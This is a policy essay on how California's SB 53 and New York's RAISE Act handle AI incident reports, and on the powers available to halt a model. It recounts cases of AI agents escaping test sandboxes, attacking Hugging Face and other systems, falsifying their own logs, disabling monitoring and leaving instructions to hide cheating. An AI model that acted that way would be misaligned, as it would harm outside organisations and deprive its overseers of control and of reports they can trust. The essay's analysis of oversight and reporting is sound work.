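The first version of New York's RAISE Act gave an emergency agency a larger role than the final law does. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, that version required developers to send their audit reports to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services and let it see their unredacted safety protocols. The final law gives the main role to a financial regulator, while California and Illinois send incident reports to their emergency agencies.

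An emergency agency such as Cal OES is a natural choice to receive reports if the main aim is to warn people who might be hurt next. California's portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which also gives public bodies free membership of a national network for sharing information about cyberattacks. If a developer reported that its agents were breaking into hospital computers, the centre would probably know whom to warn. Cal OES is also part of the Governor's office, so an urgent report could reach the Governor quickly.

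A financial regulator is better suited to asking whether a company has its risks under control. The Department of Financial Services already enforces a cybersecurity regulation (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*) and is used to handling companies' confidential information. It can keep asking questions long after an emergency has passed. Its experience with AI is less relevant than it sounds. In the Governor's statement at the signing of the RAISE Act (EIN Presswire, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*), the department's acting head, Kaitlin Asrow, points to its rules for financial companies that adopt AI, but a bank that uses a model to assess loans poses very different problems from a laboratory whose model has started to falsify its own logs.

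Suppose Cal OES and the DFS office both receive the same short report, which says that a model disabled part of its developer's monitoring and that the developer believes it has regained control. Cal OES might check whether anyone outside the company was in danger, find that no one was, and reasonably conclude that there was no emergency. The DFS office might ask for the company's response plan and start a six-week review. Each response would be sensible for that agency, but both could miss the possibility that the model would do the same thing again within days, with more success.

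To notice that, an agency needs somebody who understands how these models behave, and a rule for getting the report to that person quickly. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues consider the sorting of incident information one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Their co-author Michael Chen has since joined Cal OES, so the agency has at least begun to hire people who have thought about the problem.

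A simple sorting rule could reasonably start from New York's considerations for sharing a report. Reports of incidents that were severe or might still be going on would go to a specialist the same day, and the rest could wait until the next working day. Cal OES could adopt a similar rule as an internal procedure without new legislation, because nothing in section 22757.13 prevents it from reading reports quickly.

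New York's law is better designed for a conditional halt, mainly because its office can demand more information and share the internal-use summaries. California started nearly a year earlier and has a shorter route to the Governor. If the first alarming report had arrived in late 2026, Cal OES would probably have been the better place to send it, because the DFS office was still hiring.

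## Finding incidents that companies do not report

Cal OES and the DFS office can review only the reports they receive, so someone else has to notice when a developer doesn't report an incident. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local.

### The 80 losses of control

The best evidence of how many incidents the state doesn't hear about comes from a lawsuit. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September 2026. He subpoenaed the company on 30 September, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), and sued it on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR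 reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

Nobody outside OpenAI can work out what share of the 80 incidents it has made public. That would require a list of all 80, and the state complains that OpenAI won't give it details of the full set. It would also require agreement on what counts as one incident. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a case, published in September, in which an unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its own work. OpenAI found 27 instances of this but published them as a single case. Counted separately, they would equal about a third of the 80.

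The figure of 80 is also easy to overstate. No court has tested the allegations, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A statement from Bonta's office, quoted in Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, blurs this distinction by calling them "cyber incidents". Mills (2026) is wrong to describe all of them as undisclosed in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, because Bonta counts the Hugging Face attack among them and OpenAI announced that attack in July.

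OpenAI probably didn't have to report most of the 80 incidents, and perhaps didn't have to report any, because nobody appears to have been hurt in the agent incidents known so far. A few of the 80 might fall under the deception category, but an official would need the details to check. The number is therefore stronger evidence that the law leaves out many incidents than that OpenAI broke it.

OpenAI and the state disagree about how much the company has told investigators. Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, alleging that it answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. In the statement quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues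 OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he adds that the lawsuit singles OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, but he doesn't dispute the count of 80.

Pusateri said in October that OpenAI had notified affected organisations, so some of the few dozen messages may be those notices. If so, some victims knew about incidents that the state learned of only by demanding documents.

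Bonta's investigation produced a number that the public had not learned from any incident report, but it was slow. He sued 128 days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and he said he still lacked a full picture 47 days after serving the subpoena. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that is also seeking information from the company. Bonta said in September that he was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. These inquiries followed a breach that was already public, and an attorney general is much less likely to investigate a company that has kept its incidents quiet.

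### Victims and the public

Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, but an outsider rarely knows enough to fill in the form. Even Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it, and an ordinary website owner would know less. To recognise a critical safety incident in which nobody was hurt, the owner would have to know that a frontier developer's model was involved and that it had deceived its developer, and such deception is almost impossible to see from outside.

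Victims also vary widely in how closely they watch their own systems. Hugging Face found its intruder within days, but the Australian government apparently learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI's email. The German website that OpenAI's agents hijacked in the spring was a dormant wiki, so there may have been nobody to notice. Incidents that stay inside the developer, such as the takeover of Artifactory in June, are often the earliest warnings, but they have no outside victim who could report them.

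So far, journalists and independent researchers have been a more effective check than the public form. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, Reuters exposed the wiki episode and reported that OpenAI officials had known about it and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages, only after others had reported it.

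The EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed may not cover the wiki either. It sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a wiki full of agents doesn't fit either category cleanly. OpenAI did respond to press coverage by promising a disclosure framework within weeks. But reporters work on the stories they happen to find, and a halt couldn't depend on one of them finding the right website in time.

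### Employees

Employees can see an incident before it affects anyone outside the company. California protects two overlapping groups of employees from retaliation, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI.

Any employee may report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, including SB 53, to any government or law enforcement agency or to someone with authority inside the company. Examples include a company's failure to report a critical safety incident, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework.

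Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents ("covered employees") may also report a danger when no law has been broken. They must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk has created "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with power to deal with the problem, but the list doesn't include Cal OES. An employee's warning and the company's report about the same model could therefore go to different offices, which might not connect them.

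It isn't clear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term could cover most staff whose work involves safety, or only a small team that handles catastrophic risks. It supports the broad reading partly by arguing that security engineers guard against theft of model weights that leads to "loss of property". The final definition of a critical safety incident doesn't include those words, so the broad reading is somewhat weaker than LawAI suggests. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility for protection.

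Suppose an engineer on call at OpenAI on 27 June had disagreed with the decision to let the ExploitGym run continue and had phoned the attorney general. To claim protection as a covered employee, the engineer would have needed reasonable grounds to connect the agents' misuse of Artifactory with a catastrophic risk. That connection would have been hard to justify on the evidence available that day.

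The engineer could have argued instead that OpenAI was breaking its own safety framework, but OpenAI has more than one. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices align with legal requirements, including SB 53, and has a section on detecting critical safety incidents, responding to them and reporting them externally. The state's complaint, however, accuses OpenAI of failing to provide the continuous monitoring promised in its older Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI says some of its practices under that document go beyond what the law requires. An employee who reported a broken promise from the older document might find that the company had not violated SB 53.

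The engineer would therefore have taken a legal risk to give the most useful warning of the summer. If OpenAI had retaliated, the state could have fined it up to $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. A lawsuit by the engineer would have been a stronger deterrent, because a court could award damages and the law puts much of the burden of proof on the employer. According to NPR, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety, though he hasn't yet had to prove it.

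Large developers must also run an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. They must give monthly updates to each person who raises a concern and tell their board about all such concerns every quarter. But the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks after the alert of 27 June, so a warning passed on as slowly as the law allows would have reached the directors too late.

The lack of protection for contractors may be the most damaging gap. LawAI notes that frontier companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that they count as an employee. Outside evaluation firms get no protection for making reports or helping a government investigation, even though their staff may be the first to see a model do something alarming.

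### Investigators and auditors

Researchers from METR and Redwood saw more of the Hugging Face attack than any other outsiders because OpenAI gave them access. Without that access, the public probably wouldn't know that agents had falsified parts of their own records, a finding that bears directly on whether the attack was reportable.

OpenAI also limited what the researchers could review. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security failures extended, or how effectively it investigated and fixed the problem. Their review window opened on 26 June, 49 days after an agent first tried to break into Artifactory. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought the researchers did a good job but said their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". Those failures, such as the decision of 27 June, matter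 a lot for early warning.

Outsiders could get access sooner. On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would be able to monitor its systems during testing before release, according to Mills. Evaluators watching a test could notice an escape within hours, whereas the METR and Redwood researchers published their findings 44 days after the attack ended. But OpenAI invited the evaluators voluntarily and could presumably withdraw their access. A confidentiality agreement might also keep them from telling the state what they saw.

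A developer can't dismiss an auditor so easily if the law requires one. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, but SB 53 does not. Calvin argues that under SB 1047 California could have begun setting up audits earlier. Senator Wiener believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Illinois's SB 315 will require independent safety audits, and Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* mentions a proposal in Congress to require independent security audits of developers of the most powerful models.

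An annual audit wouldn't give much early warning by itself. An auditor who visited each May would have found the June takeover almost a year late. Audits could still make companies more honest, because staff who decide not to report something would know that an outsider might read their reasons. For that to work, the developer would have to record each serious alert and why it decided the event didn't qualify, and the auditor would need a right to see those records. An auditor who received only the incident reports the company had filed would be no more able than Cal OES to find unreported incidents.

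### OpenAI's voluntary framework

OpenAI's voluntary framework of 16 September, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, covers misalignment, meaning behaviour that doesn't fit the goals, instructions or safety limits a model is supposed to follow. According to ITPro, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" because it often waited to combine several cases into one report.

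Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. Senior safety and alignment staff then decide whether it needs investigation, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* explains. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, but sets no timetable for complex ones.

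| | SB 53 | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm | Behaviour that departs from a model's goals, instructions or safety limits |
| Who decides whether a case qualifies | The developer | OpenAI's senior safety and alignment staff |
| Who reads the report | Cal OES, in confidence | Anyone |
| Time allowed | 15 days from discovery | 6 or 12 business days, or no fixed limit |
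| Penalty for silence | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | None |

OpenAI's threshold is far lower and covers incidents that a state emergency agency would not be expected to handle. In one of the six cases it published with the framework, a model found the answer to a question about lake sizes, was asked for a source, and uploaded its own file to the internet to have something to cite.

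Another case comes closer to the law's deception category. According to The Business Times, an unreleased OpenAI model left instructions during training to ignore the company's rules and hide cheating, writing, "You do not answer to corporations or governments." This looks like an attempt to deceive the developer, and OpenAI apparently wasn't running a test designed to produce it. But it would be hard to show that hiding cheating in training materially increased catastrophic risk, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report this case either.

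OpenAI's reporting framework is weakest for the incidents most relevant to a halt. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have been assigned to the track without a timetable. Even 12 business days is 16 to 18 calendar days, slightly longer than California's deadline. The earliest of the six cases dated from October 2025, so OpenAI took about 11 months to publish it.

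No one can use the reports to measure a trend, either. OpenAI warns that they describe individual instances and aren't evidence of how often misalignment occurs. If it published four cases one month and eight the next, its models might be getting worse, or its staff might be flagging more cases. Before drawing any conclusion, a regulator would need to know how many agents OpenAI had run and how closely it had watched them.

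### Will companies keep volunteering?

The public has learned much more from voluntary disclosure than from SB 53's reporting duty. This is partly by design, since reports to Cal OES are confidential. But the law also covers so little that the state may not have learned much more than the public. In early October, for example, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. This is close to the law's deception category, though it may not meet every condition. The public knows about it because OpenAI decided to publish, and has no way to find out whether OpenAI also filed a report with Cal OES.

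There are good reasons to doubt that this openness will last. NPR notes that California drew on OpenAI's own disclosures in its lawsuit, and lawyers at every AI company will have noticed. A company that publishes its failures may seem more dangerous than a rival that checks less carefully or discloses less. OpenAI also adopted its framework under heavy pressure from the press, and that pressure may fade. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents, but months late, according to The Indian Express.

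The lawsuit could also encourage companies to disclose incidents. Bonta's case rests partly on the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, so a company that admits its failures early might be safer in court than one that hides them. Companies also have a reason to disclose incidents their employees know about, because a company usually looks worse when somebody else reveals an incident.

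OpenAI argues that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and it wants clear incident-reporting rules in federal law. It is right, especially where a halt is concerned, because OpenAI could lawfully stop writing these voluntary reports as soon as a government began treating them as grounds for stopping a model.

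## What powers exist to stop a model after a report

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an official order a pause in training, withdraw a model from use or inspect its developer. A developer that files a proper report on time has met its reporting duty and may keep running the model.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model that quietly gained control of a power grid's safety systems told Cal OES on day 14. The developer could lawfully still be running the model on day 15, unless its own safety framework ruled that out. Yet California could fine the developer if it switched the model off within the hour but didn't report the incident until day 16.

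### What the fines punish

California's penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), covers four failures by a large frontier developer: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its safety framework, not reporting an incident, and not following its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* covers the same four failures and sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

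Building or running a dangerous model is not one of the four violations. A company could train an extremely dangerous model without being fined, provided it described the danger accurately and followed its own plan. The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, though fines for several violations could add up.

Both laws forbid every frontier developer to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but only large frontier developers can be fined for doing so.

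The closest either law comes to requiring a developer to stop a model is the fine for breaking its safety framework. If a company's framework promised to suspend any model that deceived its monitors, continuing to run one would violate the law. But the company writes its own framework and can change it. AGORA's copy of SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so a company could drop the promise during an incident and publish its reasons up to a month later. Even if the company broke the promise openly, the state would be entitled to a fine, but the model could keep running.

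The DFS office can't use New York's registration rule to stop a model, because it can't reject a company's disclosure statement on the ground that the model is dangerous.

SB 53 provides for one kind of urgent court order, which protects whistleblowers. An employee in a safety role who suffers retaliation can ask a judge for temporary relief. The judge must grant it if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and the order stays in force during an appeal. A court could therefore quickly reinstate an engineer fired for warning about a model, but SB 53 gives the court no similar power over the model.

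The lack of an inspection power may matter as much. Both laws let companies redact sensitive passages in the documents they publish, but require them to keep the full versions for five years. Neither has a clause allowing Cal OES or the DFS office to ask for those versions, read a model's logs or question the engineers. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas under his general powers, but he and OpenAI are still disputing what it must provide to him.

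### What legislators took out

Earlier bills in both states went further. California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Its April 2024 version would also have required them to report every AI safety incident to a more specialised body, a new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology.

The shutdown requirement addressed whether a company could stop a model, which is separate from whether the state could make it do so. In June 2026 OpenAI's staff could apparently have ended the ExploitGym run but advised against ending it, so a better way to shut it down wouldn't have changed that decision. The requirement would still have been useful, because an order to stop only works if the company can carry it out. During the July attack, the agents worked partly from a server outside OpenAI, so switching off the company's own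 machines might not have ended everything they had started.

New York's legislature came closer to creating a power to halt a model. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to a summary on the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or over $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something), according to the financial news site PYMNTS.

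| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act in force from 2027 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for a later violation | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Injunctions under the act itself | Yes | Not mentioned | Only to protect whistleblowers |

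Morrison Foerster describes the lower fines in the 2026 amendment as bringing New York closer to California. Late changes to SB 53 had also cut California's maximum fine, from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

Under the June 2025 version, the attorney general could have taken an incident report to a judge, argued that it showed an unreasonable risk, and asked for an order withdrawing the model. Such an order would have been slower and harder to get than a direct order from an official, since the meaning of "unreasonable" is open to much dispute.

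A ban on deployment also might not have helped much with the Hugging Face attack, because it probably wouldn't have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the activity. But an attorney general could at least have asked a court whether GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was safe to leave on the market.

### Three requests to the courts

Both laws leave other legal remedies in place, so anyone who wants to stop a model can still use older law. Three plaintiffs did this in the autumn of 2026, and one asked for something close to a halt.

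On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing AI models without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He could move fairly quickly because he had sued OpenAI in June over the dangers of ChatGPT, particularly to children, and only had to file a motion in that case.

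Florida Attorney General Uthmeier relied on public evidence, much of it from OpenAI, in his motion to bar the company from developing new AI. The motion covers the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. The motion also quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who saw "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. OpenAI's leaders had been asking governments for regulation, and Uthmeier presented his motion as the answer to their "cry for help".

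The request is a clumsy way to stop dangerous models. As reported, it covers "any" AI model, so OpenAI would need outside approval for a small model that sorts emails as well as for one that can break into companies' computer systems. The same list includes requests about children's data and chatbots that prolong conversations. Uthmeier has to show a "clear legal right" to the order, mainly by persuading the judge that he will probably win the case. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentioned the request but no ruling.

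The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco the day after Florida filed. The group wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, acted after Hugging Face indicated it wouldn't sue. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

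The group faces at least two difficulties. It doesn't claim that OpenAI's agents hacked it, so it has to rely on the state's unfair competition law for the right to sue. And the anti-hacking law it cites prohibits "intentionally" getting into computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a sandbox. Even if the group won, the order would mostly prohibit conduct that is already illegal. It could make another breach more expensive, but it wouldn't restrict which models OpenAI trains.

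California's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, has the best chance of changing how OpenAI works. Attorney General Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety and by letting its agents into other organisations' systems. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

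The title page of the California Attorney General's complaint cites those two older laws but not SB 53. Bonta probably chose them for a practical reason. Under SB 53 he could have sought a fine, but Cal OES had already told legislators that the attack fell below the reporting threshold. The older laws allow him to seek an injunction and to ask the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to.

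The fines in this case are tiny by comparison. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court could reach a much larger figure by counting violations differently, but the injunction is the part that could prevent another attack. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Those measures would make testing safer while letting it continue.

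The exchange of documents before trial might also give a fuller account of what happened, according to Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor interviewed for *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). Myrow cautions, from her own reporting on Silicon Valley, that this depends on the case not settling first. OpenAI has an obvious reason to settle, and Bonta might accept if the company agreed to the safeguards he wants.

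### The Governor's emergency powers

The fastest legal route in California may be the California Emergency Services Act, which SB 53 doesn't mention. The act lets the Governor proclaim a state of emergency when disaster or extreme peril threatens people or property in the state, and then use the state's police power in the affected area. Newsom relied on it in March 2020 when he ordered Californians to stay at home because of COVID-19. Since the Governor can use this power to close most of the state's businesses, he could plausibly also use it to close one company's test environment.

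The Governor's emergency power would suit an attack in progress much better than an early warning. The act lists emergencies such as fires, floods and epidemics. The list is open-ended, but the danger has to be too great for a single city or county to handle. AI agents shutting down hospitals across the state would probably qualify. A report that a model had falsified its logs, with nobody hurt, probably wouldn't, because the Governor would have to persuade a court that a risk visible only to specialists already amounted to extreme peril.

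A lack of information could also delay the use of this power. Cal OES may send an incident report to the Governor but doesn't have to, and a report that arrived on the 15th day would remove most of the speed that makes the power attractive.

The Governor would also have financial reasons to hesitate before stopping OpenAI or Anthropic on the basis of a four-item form. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) puts AI-related venture capital in California at $366 billion in 2026, about half of it linked to those two companies. According to budget projections, this money helped turn a multibillion-dollar state deficit into a surplus.

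### Federal agencies

After the Hugging Face attack, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an investigation of the whole industry. Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. A federal anti-hacking law also covers this kind of break-in. A prosecution would punish someone for the attack, but it would restrict later training runs only if a judge or a settlement added conditions.

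The Trump administration has also shown little support for state action. In an executive order of December 2025, quoted by Hindustan Times, the president said AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of 50 different state ones. A state official who wanted federal help to stop a model would be asking an administration committed to light regulation.

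### When companies stop themselves

The broadest stop on OpenAI's work in the months after the attack was self-imposed. On 25 September, OpenAI reported that all training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models "remain paused". It paused this work because an agent had escaped from a training run on 20 September. Tom's Hardware counts this as OpenAI's second pause in less than three months. Anthropic also voluntarily paused some of its work that summer.

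| Action | Date | Days after the break-in of 11 July | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs | 19 July | 8 | The runs end |
| OpenAI announces its second pause | 25 September | 76 | Work on its most capable models stops until OpenAI decides otherwise |
| Florida asks for a temporary injunction | 28 September | 79 | None until a judge rules |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sues | 29 September | 80 | None until a judge rules |
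| California sues | 16 November | 128 | None until a judge rules |

OpenAI announced the September pause within five days of the incident that prompted it, which is faster than the table suggests. A court is unlikely to act that quickly, because a company knows which models are running and can stop them without having to prove anything.

But the company also decides when to start again. OpenAI says it will resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place", and it has been wrongly confident before. In July, agents were back on the internet a day after it restarted its cyber evaluations. An outside check on the restart might have helped more than a faster stop, and Florida is asking for roughly that kind of check.

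Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September that the company "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that they can be kept under human control. This is a demanding standard, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had been met. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), repeating a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that Bonta signed when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, which requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The agreement was in place throughout the summer of 2026 but did not prevent the Hugging Face attack.

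OpenAI also had strong outside reasons to stop in September, because investigators, reporters and members of Congress were watching. A company under less scrutiny, or one that thought a rival was about to overtake it, might well choose differently with the same evidence.

### The case for gathering evidence first

Newsom and Wiener deliberately chose a modest law, which fits the view that a legislature should find out what goes wrong before it decides what to forbid. In the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), Wiener describes guardrails "to understand and reduce risk", and Newsom presents SB 53 as a way to work with AI companies without "submitting to industry". According to the law's findings, more legislation may be needed later for smaller companies and for models behind the frontier.

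There were good reasons not to write a stopping rule in 2025. Nobody had yet seen several hundred agents break out of a test and attack another company, so legislators might have aimed the rule at the wrong events, and a mistaken halt would cost a company a great deal. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected even to the law as passed, complaining that it made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks" instead of addressing demonstrable harms.

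Arnold and Llerena point out that states lack expertise and political legitimacy in national security, which is another reason for caution. Even OpenAI's own responders, who had the logs, misjudged the alert of 27 June. An official with a short statement and no specialist to call could easily do worse, by stopping something harmless or letting something dangerous continue.

A modest law is also easier to defend in court. The AI company xAI is challenging another California law, partly on free speech grounds. That law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and a federal district court refused to block it while the case continues. xAI has appealed. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* warns that the case could invalidate or weaken transparency laws across the country. Companies that fight a duty to publish a summary would certainly fight an order to stop training.

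These arguments are good reasons not to let a single official at Cal OES shut down a model, but they don't explain why nobody there may inspect one. An inspection would leave the model running and produce the evidence the law was meant to gather. If California wants to learn before it acts, it should want to see the logs, but under SB 53 it gets only the four-item form.

The argument about hypothetical risks is also weaker now. By the time Bonta sued, the risk of agents escaping from tests and attacking outsiders was already documented. The argument for waiting for evidence before acting assumes that the law will collect it, but this evidence came from OpenAI, its victims, reporters and outside researchers.

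### How far one state can reach

California is better placed than other states to stop OpenAI because the company is based in San Francisco. A California judge can give orders to OpenAI's managers, who would have to obey or risk contempt of court. If a training run were on servers in Texas, the judge couldn't send anyone to unplug them but could still order the company to stop using them. OpenAI would probably argue on appeal that one state was regulating work done in another. Myrow thinks a ruling in California could also influence rival companies, many of which the state's courts could reach just as easily.

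Other states would find it harder. Florida's motion relies on a consumer protection law whose injunctions are "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that an order would have force beyond Florida. Such an order might keep a product away from Floridians while OpenAI trained its successor elsewhere. New York's law applies only to models with a link to the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit may help the law survive legal challenges, but it also means that the law doesn't cover a model trained and tested entirely outside New York until somebody brings the model into the state.

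SB 53 also overrides any city or county rule made since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, couldn't pass its own rule for stopping a model from a developer based there.

SB 53 gives way to federal law, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If California added a stopping rule to SB 53 and kept this contract exception, a developer with a contract to keep a model running for a federal agency could argue that the rule didn't apply to that work.

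OpenAI responded to Florida that policies should cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The objection serves OpenAI's interests as a defendant, but it is fair. A court order against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI. A rival with a similar model and a similarly insecure sandbox could continue until someone sued it too, and a developer based in China might never have to answer to a California court.

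## Tying a report to a mandatory stop

Regulators in other fields already use incident reports to stop dangerous work. The rules for drug trials, nuclear plants and driverless cars link reports to stops in different ways, and a legislature could borrow from all of them.

### Drug trials

Under federal regulations, published online in the government's eCFR, a company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company may begin testing 30 days later unless the FDA objects.

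During the trial, the company has 15 days to report any suspected side effect that is serious and unexpected, or seven days if it is fatal or life-threatening. The company must report once evidence suggests that the drug caused the effect, even without proof. A single case is enough for some injuries that drugs are known to cause, such as liver damage. The company must also report any clinically important rise in the rate of a serious reaction it already knew about. A similar rule for AI might have revealed the rise in serious unauthorised communication during OpenAI's training run, which the company measured only after the Hugging Face attack.

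After a report, an FDA division director decides whether to stop the trial by imposing a clinical hold. The director can order the hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. One ground is an "unreasonable and significant risk" to the participants. Another is that the company hasn't supplied enough of the required information to assess the risk. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that submitted only a four-item form could lose permission to continue for that reason alone.

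Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the company before ordering a hold on a clinical trial. The FDA has 30 days to answer the company's complete response to the hold, but even if it misses that deadline, the trial can't resume until the FDA tells the company it may.

The comparison between drug trials and AI is weakest on evidence. Doctors in a trial monitor enrolled patients, and a control group can show how often the same illness occurs without the drug. An AI developer has no control group, and the people its model harms may never have heard of the experiment. Unlike a drug, an AI model might also falsify the records used to monitor its effects.

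### Nuclear plants

A nuclear operator often has to shut down a reactor first and report the event afterwards. eCFR's *Technical specifications* requires a reactor's licence to include safety limits on important quantities such as temperature and pressure. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down without having to judge how worrying the event was. Automatic devices must act before the reactor reaches the limit. The operator must also shut down the reactor, or take a remedial action the licence allows, when essential equipment falls below its required standard, even if the reactor is running normally.

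An older model specification from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required an operator that couldn't meet the conditions for running a reactor to put it on standby within one hour, reach hot shutdown within six more and reach cold shutdown within another 30. The total of 37 hours is about half the time New York allows an AI developer to file a report.

An operator that starts a required shutdown must also tell the NRC within four hours, according to eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. It has eight hours to report a fault that could have prevented a safe shutdown, even if no shutdown was needed at the time. The AI equivalent would be a duty to report that a model had disabled its monitoring, whether or not it then did anything harmful. While an event continues, the operator must immediately report any plant behaviour "that is not understood".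 eCFR's *Licensee event report system* allows 60 days for a written report. The NRC wants the immediate notice partly because it may need to act at once.

After a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator has to find the cause and record how it will prevent a repeat. Only the NRC can then authorise a restart.

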